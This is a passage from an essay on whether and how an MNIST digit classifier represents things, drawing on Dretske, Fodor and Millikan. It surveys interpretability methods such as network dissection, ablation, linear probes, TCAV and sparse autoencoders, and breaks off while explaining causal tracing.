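The same problem arises along the causal path from the digit to the state. The cause of $R$ might be an 8, a pattern of ink with two closed loops, or an array of 784 numbers. Dretske's example is a kind of bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which steer it down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above it can steer it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. We can say that the internal magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-poor water was, or that they correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field.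 Likewise, we can say that the network misrepresented the digit or that it correctly represented the pixels.

Perhaps a state stands only for what causes it under normal conditions, which would exclude smudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports Fodor's objection that this doesn't explain why a state that means one thing in normal conditions can't mean something broader in abnormal ones. The proposal is also harder to apply to MNIST, because messy handwriting is a normal part of the data.

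Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes sometimes make people think of dogs, but only because dogs do, and dogs would still do so even if foxes didn't. So the thought is about dogs. This seems at first to work for the smudged 3. Further training could teach the network to label smudged threes correctly without affecting its response to eights, but a change that stopped eights from producing $R$ would probably stop smudged threes from producing it too.

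It has trouble, though, with causes further along the path from the digit to $R$. If people started writing 8 differently, eights would no longer produce $R$, but the old pattern of ink still would. If we instead altered the network so that the old pattern no longer produced $R$, today's eights would stop producing it too. The dependence therefore makes $R$ stand for the pattern, not the digit. The encyclopedia also reports an objection from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa that a microelectrode could produce the relevant brain state independently of dogs. This is mostly a thought experiment for a brain, but in a digit network an experimenter can produce any state by overwriting activations, so $R$ will always have a cause that doesn't depend on eights.

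### What the training labels settle

A natural reply is that the labels fix the content. People trained the network to label threes as 3, so when it labels a smudged 3 as 8, it is wrong. Dretske proposed something similar for animals. During a learning period, a teacher trains an animal until one of its internal states responds to dogs. Once the state has that function, any response to a fox is an error.

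Fodor made two objections. One is that there is no principled line between learning and having finished learning. This is a serious problem for children, but much less so for the running network, whose weights stop changing after the fifth pass through the data. (Someone could always resume training, but then there would be a definite moment at which they did.)

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose the learner sees its first fox just after training ends, and the fox produces the "dog" state. The fox would have produced the same state just before training ended, so we could equally say that the learner had acquired a state for "dog or fox" and is now using it correctly.

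For a network, we have a partial answer, because the loss determines how training would have changed the weights in the counterfactual case. If the smudged 3 had appeared in training with the label 3, its loss would have been $-\log 0.08$, or about 2.5. The slope for the weights into the output for 8 would have been $0.90\,h_j$, and a step against this slope lowers the score for 8. With the label 8, the slope would have been $(0.90 - 1)\,h_j = -0.10\,h_j$, and the step would have raised the score. The two descriptions of $R$ therefore imply corrections in opposite directions, and we know which one training would have made.

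This works only because we assumed that the image would have had the label 3. Somebody has to supply that label, and Fodor objected that this makes the theory rely on the teacher's intentions. He wanted to explain how thoughts get their meaning without anyone giving it to them, so this was a decisive failing. The objection seems less damaging for digits, which get their meaning by convention anyway. But mislabelled images show that the labels alone can't set the standard. If a clerk accidentally labels a clean 3 as an 8, the loss pushes the network towards classifying it as an 8. We want to say that the label was wrong, which means that the standard is what the clerk *should* have entered.

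Ruth Millikan looks instead at what happens after the state occurs. In Millikan's theory, one system produces a representation and another, the consumer, uses it. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and its tongue shoots out. The tongue system exists because this fed the frog's ancestors, so the signal stands for frog food, even when the frog snaps at a pellet. If a bank uses a digit network to read cheques, the consumer is the accounting system, which works as intended only if the output matches the digit the customer wrote. Reading a smudged 3 as an 8 moves the wrong amount of money, so it is an error regardless of the training labels.

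Critics say that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, so its signal should perhaps stand for "uninfected food". For a classifier that reads cheques in a bank, the content might become "3, on a cheque that won't bounce". Millikan replies that the producer would have to be sensitive to something that carried this extra information. Nothing in the image of a digit carries it. More strangely, the theory implies that the same weights could have content in a bank but none on an unused hard disk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these theories mostly accept that physical duplicates can differ in what they represent.

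There is also a dispute about whether the smudge counts as the network's error, since the network performed its calculation as usual and only the image was unusual. Harding allows that an unfavorable environment can produce an incorrect representation, but notes that followers of an approach associated with Karen Neander usually deny this.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a simple algorithm that matches a network on every input except one, which the network gets wrong. A slightly more complicated algorithm, with an exception built in for that input, matches the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network runs the complicated algorithm and makes no mistake. To say that it misrepresents the input, we have to prefer the simple algorithm, even though it describes the network less accurately. They suggest two possible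 reasons for doing so. A larger system may tend to correct the odd answer, or the simple algorithm may predict more.

Both reasons favour "8" over "8 or smudged 3". More training on labelled images would correct the odd answer, which we would expect if the content is "8" but not if it is the disjunction. So there is a fairly good case for calling the response to the smudged 3 an error, although the case depends on the people and procedures around the network as well as on its weights. The labels also apply only to outputs, and the loss has no term for hidden units, so the content of a hidden state needs a further argument.

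### When two properties coincide

Labels are no help at all when two properties coincide throughout the data. Suppose that every training image of an 8 has two closed loops, and no other training image does. Let one person label the images according to whether they show an 8, and another according to whether they contain two closed loops. They produce the same list of labels, so for any setting $\theta$ of the network's parameters,

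$$L_{\text{eight}}(\theta) = L_{\text{loops}}(\theta)$$

If the two training runs use the same starting weights and image order, they differ only in what the labellers intended, and they produce identical networks. The mutual information is the same for both properties, and so is the result of every probe and intervention on those images.

Images with only some of the properties, such as an 8 with a gap in it, can show which one the network responds to, but not which one it is *supposed* to respond to. The same difficulty arises for natural selection. A rabbit that freezes at anything that looks like a dog survives just as well as one that freezes only at dogs, if the lookalikes are rare.

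#### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a version of MNIST in which two properties nearly coincide. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second, and 90% in the test set.

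A classifier that uses only shape can get 75% right on every dataset, while one that uses only colour gets 80% and 90% on the training sets but 10% on the test set.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training, colours removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

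It is tempting to say that the ordinary network made a mistake in going by colour. But the label noise made colour the better clue. On the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time, and adding shape can't improve on that, because whenever the two disagree colour is the better bet. (The network's 87.4% is a little higher than this, so it must have fitted some of the noise.)

The two ways of describing the smudged 3 now apply to most of the test set. If the intended digit class determines what the network's states stand for, the network misrepresents the class of most test images. If the states stand for whatever explains the network's success in training, they stand for colour and nearly always represent it correctly.

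In this case the data did contain a way to tell the properties apart, because the strength of the colour clue differed between the training sets. The 2019 method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$R^e$ is the average loss on training set $e$, $\Phi$ is the network's score for one label over the other, and $w$ is a number that multiplies this score. The penalty is zero only if making the score slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss on any training set. If the network uses colour, the right score is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in one training set and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the other, so no single score suits both. If it uses shape, the right score is $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ in both.

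The method has not worked well outside this example. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ordinary training with a range of such methods on seven datasets, all tuned equally carefully, and finds that ordinary training does about as well as any of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of the method can miss the intended property even on very simple problems similar to Colored MNIST. Even in this example, if both training sets had used the wrong colour equally often, the penalty could not have discouraged the classifier from relying on colour.

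### Right sums from wrong digits

Coincidence can also affect the internal states of a system whose outputs are all correct. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) study systems in which a neural network turns an image into concepts and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training usually supplies the correct answers but not the correct concepts, so a system can learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a way of getting the right answers from the wrong concepts.

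Take a network that reads two MNIST digits separately, using the same weights for both, and passes them to a program that adds them. The training data contain only the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. Write $f(k)$ for the digit that the network reports when it sees a $k$. To get every sum right, it needs

$$f(0)+f(0)=0, \quad f(0)+f(1)=1, \quad f(2)+f(3)=5, \quad f(2)+f(4)=6$$

The first two equations force $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. If $f(2)=a$, the others give $f(3)=5-a$ and $f(4)=6-a$, where $a$ can be any integer from 0 to 5. Of these six solutions, only $a=2$ is correct. With $a=3$, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3, and it still gets every training sum right. But given 3+4, it reads 2+3 and answers 5.

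The loss is the same for all six, so minimizing it does not favour the correct one. If the six were equally likely, five out of six runs would end in a shortcut, but the architecture and starting weights may well make some more likely than others. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that counts a task's shortcuts before training. From broader experiments on both neural networks and systems with built-in rules, they concluded that obtaining good concepts is "a far-from-solved problem".

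Shortcuts also occur in tasks other than sums. If the task is to say whether exactly one of two binary digits is a 1, a network can represent every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and never make a mistake, even on complete data. In a driving example from the same work, a network can confuse pedestrians with red lights because the correct action for both is to stop. The confusion does no harm until someone reuses the network with a rule that lets emergency vehicles cross on red.

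#### Remedies

Most of the remedies amount to adding equations:

- **More sums.** Training on 2+2 requires $2f(2)=4$, which rules out all five shortcuts. Training on every pair includes $f(k)+f(k)=2k$ for each digit and leaves only the correct reading.
- **A second task.** Suppose that the network must also give the right products for the same pairs. Then 2×3 requires $a(5-a)=6$, so $a$ is 2 or 3, and 2×4 requires $a(6-a)=8$, so $a$ is 2 or 4. Only $a=2$ satisfies both.
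- **A restricted design.** Reading the digits separately already helps a great deal. A network that reads each pair as a whole could report any two digits with the right sum. There are 1, 2, 6 and 7 ways to do this for the four training sums, which makes 84 combinations instead of six.
- **Labels for the concepts.** Labelling just the 2s would be enough here, since it fixes $a$.

Bortolotti and colleagues consider labelling the concepts the only sure remedy in general, but such labels are seldom available. Another approach is to make the system's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about the concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato and colleagues combine several networks that solve the task in different ways. An even mixture of the six solutions would identify images of 0 and 1 with certainty, and would spread its probability for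 an image of a 2 evenly over the digits 0 to 5. That seems like the right response to these data, although the mixture still can't identify a 2.

The problem gets worse if the system has to learn the rules too. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti et al., 2025) extends the analysis to that case. It derives conditions under which training recovers both the concepts and the rules, and finds that existing methods often fail to meet them, even with several remedies combined.

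The misreading network is also a good test for theories of content. When the network is given a 2, its state carries information about 2s, but the adding program treats that state as a 3. If a state's content depends on what causes it, this state stands for 2 and merely has an odd label. If content depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, it stands for 3. It is then wrong every time, and the correct sums come from pairs of errors that cancel out. The second description seems better because it predicts the wrong answer to 3+4.

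### Images of nothing

A digit classifier can confidently label an image that shows no digit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with random images, then repeatedly made random changes and kept the images that a convolutional digit network scored highest. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images that look like television static to people but that the network labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. They then added an eleventh output for "not a digit" and retrained the network with such images, but the same procedure found new images that fooled it.

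The confidence is less strange than it sounds. Because the ten probabilities have to add up to 1, a score of 99.99% for 3 means only that 3 is far ahead of the other nine digits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The idea is easy to see in the running network. Multiply every pixel by a large number $\alpha$, and the biases stop mattering:

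$$h_j \approx \alpha \max\Big(0, \sum_i W_{ji}\, x_i\Big)$$

The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the largest probability approaches 1 unless there is a tie for the largest logit. High confidence therefore needn't mean that an image resembles the training data, although this isn't a way to make fooling images, because real pixels can't exceed 1.

Later work found that the problem depends on the type of classifier. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reported in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that even the best-known network trained to resist small malicious changes labelled unrecognisable images with high confidence. Their alternative learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and compares how well these models reproduce the image. The images it labelled confidently did look like digits.

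People may be somewhat like networks here. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people shown fooling images could guess the machine's label better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from image to image. A person can also guess the machine's label without being sure that an image of static is a 3.

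Someone who thinks the network has a concept of the marks can say that static is outside the concept's scope. This is a fair defence if content is relative to a task, since nobody trained the network on static or uses the network to classify it. Geiger and colleagues reason similarly about a child who has learned to judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same, but then fails with arrows. They would conclude that the child's internal state at best represents sameness within some limited domain.

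However, this defence does not extend to the claim that the network recognises threes by their strokes. Within MNIST, "three-shaped strokes" and "pixels whose weighted sum favours 3" pick out almost the same images. The two descriptions differ on static, where the network's classification follows the weighted sum. Fooling images are therefore strong evidence against the claim about strokes, though they leave open whether the network has a state that stands for threes among handwritten digits.

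## How representations are looked for inside a network

To find the state, if there is one, that stands for a closed loop in the running network, we could look at the network's 128 hidden units one at a time or at directions that combine them. Researchers started with units, because there is a short list of them, and have since mostly moved on to directions. Most methods test whether a state carries information about a property. Fewer test whether the network uses that information, and none test whether the state could be wrong.

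### Pictures of the weights

The simplest method is to draw a first-layer unit's 784 incoming weights as an image. A detector for a short edge would show up as a band of positive weights, where ink excites the unit, beside a band of negative ones.

Part of the picture of a unit's input weights is noise. The slope of the loss for the weight $W_{ji}$ is $\delta_j x_i$, where $\delta_j$ is the error that backpropagation passes back to unit $j$. A corner pixel has no ink in any training image, so this slope is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. Two units can therefore look different and still respond identically to every training digit. Even a clean edge wouldn't show that the unit matters, because that depends on its output weights. The method doesn't apply to deeper layers of a fully connected network, where the weights connect to other units instead of pixels and so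 don't form a picture.

### Inputs that excite a unit

*Activation maximisation* can be used on a unit at any depth in the network. One version runs a set of images through the network and selects those that activate the unit most. The other makes an image by starting with noise, calculating how each pixel affects the unit's activation, adjusting all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeating the last two steps. Someone then looks at the images and describes what they show.

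Interpreting a unit by the images that excite it most assumes that those images are typical of what it responds to, and that people can see what they have in common. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts both assumptions. Images generated to excite a unit vary a lot with the starting point, the exact objective and the random seed. For one unit in a large image classifier, three attempts produced what look like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People also expect to find human concepts, so they may overlook textures they have no name for. The method also doesn't show how the unit affects the output.

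### Units against random directions

An easy way to check such descriptions is to repeat the procedure with directions that nobody has reason to think are special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They searched the test images for those that most strongly activated a given unit in a layer, and for those with the largest values of $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activations on image $x$ and $v$ is a random direction.

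Searching by single unit and searching by random direction both gave rows of similar-looking images. The researchers captioned one unit "sensitive to lower round stroke" and one random direction "sensitive to lower left loop". They got the same kind of result with AlexNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, and concluded that units are no better than random directions for finding meaning in a layer.

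The evidence for this was only visual, with no score and no independent raters. Several rows also consist almost entirely of 2s or 5s, so "responds to 2s" would be as good a caption as one about a stroke. In a network that has learned to group digits, the ten or so images out of 10,000 that rank highest along nearly any direction will tend to resemble each other. I think this undermines the method of looking at top images more than it shows that units and random directions are alike.

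Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wheels, stripes and colours. For each convolutional unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions $M_k$ with the regions $L_c$ that people had marked for concept $c$, adding up over the images:

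$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this overlap is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

They tested whether units are special by rotating the axes. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, using a random rotation $Q$. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. In the running network, for instance, replacing $h$ with $Qh$ and the output weights $V$ with $VQ^\top$ leaves every logit as it was:

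$$(VQ^\top)(Qh) = Vh$$

The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts than the original, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in two more trained AlexNets.

This is better evidence than the captions, and it has a plausible explanation. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training can treat the units' axes differently from other directions. But an overlap of 0.04 is a very weak match. Freiesleben notes that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3, and that one network had 37 units for "airplane". Bau and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection, saying that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks. The rotation test also compares units only with random mixtures of all 256 units, so some carefully chosen set of directions might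 still do better than the units.

### Selective units and what they do

A different approach looks for units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined a unit's *class selectivity* as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The result is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit with the same average for all of them.

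They then ablated units one by one, fixing each unit's activation at zero, and measured how much the test loss rose. One of their networks, an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units each, was very close to the running example. In that network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss from ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units barely raised the loss. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers.

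Class selectivity is a poor test for strokes and loops, however. Imagine a perfect loop detector, with an average activation of 1 for 0, 6, 8 and 9, and 0 for the other digits. For any one of its favourites, the average over the other nine digits is 3/9, so its selectivity is

$$\frac{1 - 1/3}{1 + 1/3} = 0.5$$

A unit that perfectly detected a feature shared by several classes would get only a mediocre score for class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which doesn't penalise a unit for responding to several classes, but they say they didn't test selectivity for features.

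The best defense of interpretable units is that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%, and the more selective a unit was, the larger its worst drop tended to be.

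With 365 classes, even a large loss of accuracy on one class hardly changes the average. This explanation works less well for the ten digits. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on threes by 20 points, it lowers overall accuracy by about 2 points, unless other digits improve. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 finding that gains in other classes often cancelled the damage. So when removing a very selective unit from an MNIST network makes almost no difference, the unit probably isn't doing much that other units can't do as well. Dropout encourages such redundancy. Morcos and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained with dropout lost very little training accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share dropped in training, which is a fifth for the running network.

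Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. To find out, they added a term to the loss that rewards or penalizes class selectivity during training. Freiesleben reports that discouraging selectivity could even improve performance, while encouraging it worsened performance.

These experiments are now several years old, and the dispute about units was never fully settled, but the question has changed. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, it is now common to look for features in directions, or in small sets of directions, rather than to expect one feature per unit.

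### Linear probes

If we don't know which direction to look at, we can train a model to find one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the activations $h$ of a layer, leave the network alone, and fit a separate linear classifier to them:

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Like thermometers, probes can be put in many places without affecting what they measure. Using a probe assumes that the property can be read as a weighted sum of activations. This is a stronger condition than the layer containing information about the property. No layer has more information about which digit an image shows than the pixels do, yet probes usually do better on later layers.

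We learn almost nothing from a probe for the digit in the network from our running example, because the output layer is already a linear classifier on the hidden activations. That layer is right about 98% of the time, so a probe should do about as well.

A probe can succeed even in an untrained network, so its success doesn't necessarily show what training achieved. Alain and Bengio also put probes into a small convolutional MNIST network before any training. As the images passed through layers of random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2%. The first ReLU made the biggest difference.

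Random layers can help a linear classifier because each random ReLU unit computes a slightly different nonlinear function of the image, and with enough units the classifier can find a useful combination. *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification* (McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues, 2014) builds whole classifiers this way. In the basic version, the weights into a large hidden layer are random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained, by least squares. Error rates below 1% required additions such as limiting each unit to a random rectangular patch of the image and basing its weights on training images. A probe can detect threes from the activations of a random layer, even though it would be odd to say that the layer represents threes.

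Probing for something other than the label looks more promising, but it has its own trap. Suppose we label every 0, 6, 8 and 9 "loop" and train a probe on those labels. The sum of the four digits' logits is

$$\ell_0 + \ell_6 + \ell_8 + \ell_9 = (V_0 + V_6 + V_8 + V_9)\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

where $V_k$ is the list of output weights for digit $k$. This is the layer's value along a single direction, so the probe could probably do well by adding up the evidence for four digits, even if nothing in the network responds to loops as such.

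### Random labels as a control

A probe can also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they invented a *control task*, which assigns each distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task (this is unrelated to the class selectivity of units).

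| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can learn nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but when measured against the control, they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

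A control for the loop probe could label four randomly chosen digits "yes". The digits with loops, {0, 6, 8, 9}, are one of 210 possible groups of four. If probes do as well on a group like {1, 2, 5, 8} as on the digits with loops, the loop probe's success is no evidence that the network has a loop state.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Low selectivity means that we can't tell where a probe's success came from, not that the information is missing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, but activations that make each word easy to identify contain most of what the control task needs. This is certain to happen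 with digits, because the activations identify the digit. The control therefore measures how much better "loop" does than other groupings, and can't separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

### Concept vectors

Probes don't show whether the network uses what they find. *Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes one step further. Freiesleben describes the procedure:

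1. Collect images that show a concept and images that don't.
2. Run them all through the trained network and record a layer's activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector $v$.
4. Add or subtract a multiple of $v$ at that layer, and see how the network's predictions change.

Kim and colleagues used this method to find that one image classifier relied on red and other colours to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

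In the running network we can work out step 4 on paper. Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the hidden layer changes the logit for digit $k$ by

$$\varepsilon \, (V_k \cdot v)$$

whatever the image is. If $v$ is a loop vector, we would hope for positive numbers for 0, 6, 8 and 9. But almost any vector, including a random one, gives some nonzero number for every digit, so the result means little until we compare it with vectors from arbitrary groups of images. And if our examples of loops are just images of those four digits, $v$ may well be close to the direction $V_0 + V_6 + V_8 + V_9$, which raises the right logits for an uninteresting reason.

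In Freiesleben's example of the same problem, basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection, so the vector for "basketball" could be a vector for "orange". TCAV also needs someone to supply examples of the concept, so it can't find a concept that people don't have.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. The motivation for them is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more *features* (properties of the input that the network keeps track of) than it has units. Each feature would be represented by a direction, and the directions would overlap. Superposition would explain why many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

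For example, two units can represent three features in superposition if the features' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the values along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and both features come out at half strength. So superposition works well only if few features are present at once.

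A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a separate network with one hidden layer that is much wider than the layer under study. If $h$ is the layer's activations, it computes

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} h + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises, on average,

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term makes the autoencoder reproduce the activations, and the second makes most of the numbers $z_j$, called *latents*, zero for any input. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, and researchers hope these directions are the network's features. At a typical expansion of 32 latents per unit, the running example's 128 units would give 4,096 latents.

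A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder tested accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

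Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so people judge autoencoders partly by whether the latents make sense. Usually a language model writes a description of each latent, and another run of the model tests whether the description predicts when the latent is active. Heap and colleagues applied this method to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In many cases the latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

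The probes on untrained MNIST layers support the same conclusion. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, in which case the autoencoder finds real structure that the network never learned. However, the gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models, and the latents in later layers became less tied to particular words only in the trained networks. Smaller here still means 70 million parameters, so it isn't clear what to expect from a digit classifier with about 100,000.

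Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect of an autoencoder's training by holding its directions, or the weights that decide when each latent is active, at or near random values. On a trained language model, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the network's behaviour. One of the restrictions is fairly loose, because a direction kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start. Even so, a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

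### Freiesleben's argument

Freiesleben draws much of this evidence together against a popular story, in which networks do what people do, must therefore have learned people's concepts, and store them in individual units. A part of a model represents a concept, for Freiesleben, if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation.** The part is active when the input is an instance of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

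A part of the network represents something here in the sense that the variable $m$ in Newton's laws represents mass. This sense doesn't require that the part be able to misrepresent anything.

Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. People routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which wouldn't work if it had learned only quirks of its training data, and TCAV gives some evidence for particular concepts. But networks also learn things that people don't use. Changes to an image that are too small for us to notice can change the label a network gives it, and work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggests that some of the patterns responsible are reliable clues to what the image shows, such as textures typical of sweaters.

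The claim about individual units has the weakest support. Units that match concepts do so loosely, many units match the same concept, and ablating one usually has little effect. Freiesleben finds Zhou and colleagues' reply unconvincing because the typical loss on a class was only around 8%. Freiesleben also guesses that removing all 37 airplane units would make little difference to recognising airplanes.

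That guess seems doubtful. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced the class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. This isn't quite the airplane experiment, because they didn't choose the units for matching a concept, but it suggests that small groups of units can matter a great deal to a class even when each does little alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites this kind of redundancy as a reason why findings about single units are hard to extend to whole networks.

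Freiesleben is probably right that concepts aren't generally represented by single units, but the evidence is also compatible with their being represented by small groups of units. Freiesleben is willing to accept the popular account for any network in which single units coactivate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. The bed unit partly meets these conditions.

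### Strokes and loops

Anyone who says that a digit network's hidden units detect strokes and loops is making both of Freiesleben's claims about that network. Little direct inspection has been done, and it doesn't support this account. The weights in 3Blue1Brown's fully connected network look nothing like edges. Szegedy and colleagues do mention strokes and loops in their captions, but they gave random directions the same captions, and their network was convolutional, a design that favours local patterns from the start. Morcos and colleagues could remove many of the most digit-specific units from their MNIST network without much effect, although a loop detector wouldn't have been one of those digit-specific units.

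Single units in a fully connected network probably don't track loops, but a direction still might. Handwritten 2s offer a way to test this, because some people write them with a small loop at the bottom left and others don't. The top images for Szegedy and colleagues' "lower left loop" direction were 2s, so it might respond to the loop or just to 2s. If it responds to the loop, its value should be higher for looped 2s than for plain ones, and removing the direction should affect the looped 2s more.

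## Causal tracing step by step

Ablating a direction shows how a network behaves without it. Causal tracing instead copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The network in our example labels the smudged 3 as an 8. Suppose it labels the clean original correctly, and we copy one hidden unit's activation from the clean run into the smudged run. If the network then labels the smudged image as a 3, changing that one activation was enough to correct the label.

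### Three runs and a fraction

The method takes three forward passes:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the clean input, and we store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the corrupted input, and we record the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, but we overwrite one activation (or several) with the stored clean value and let the calculation go on from there.

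We also have to choose a number $m$ that summarises the output, such as the logit difference $\ell_3 - \ell_8$. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

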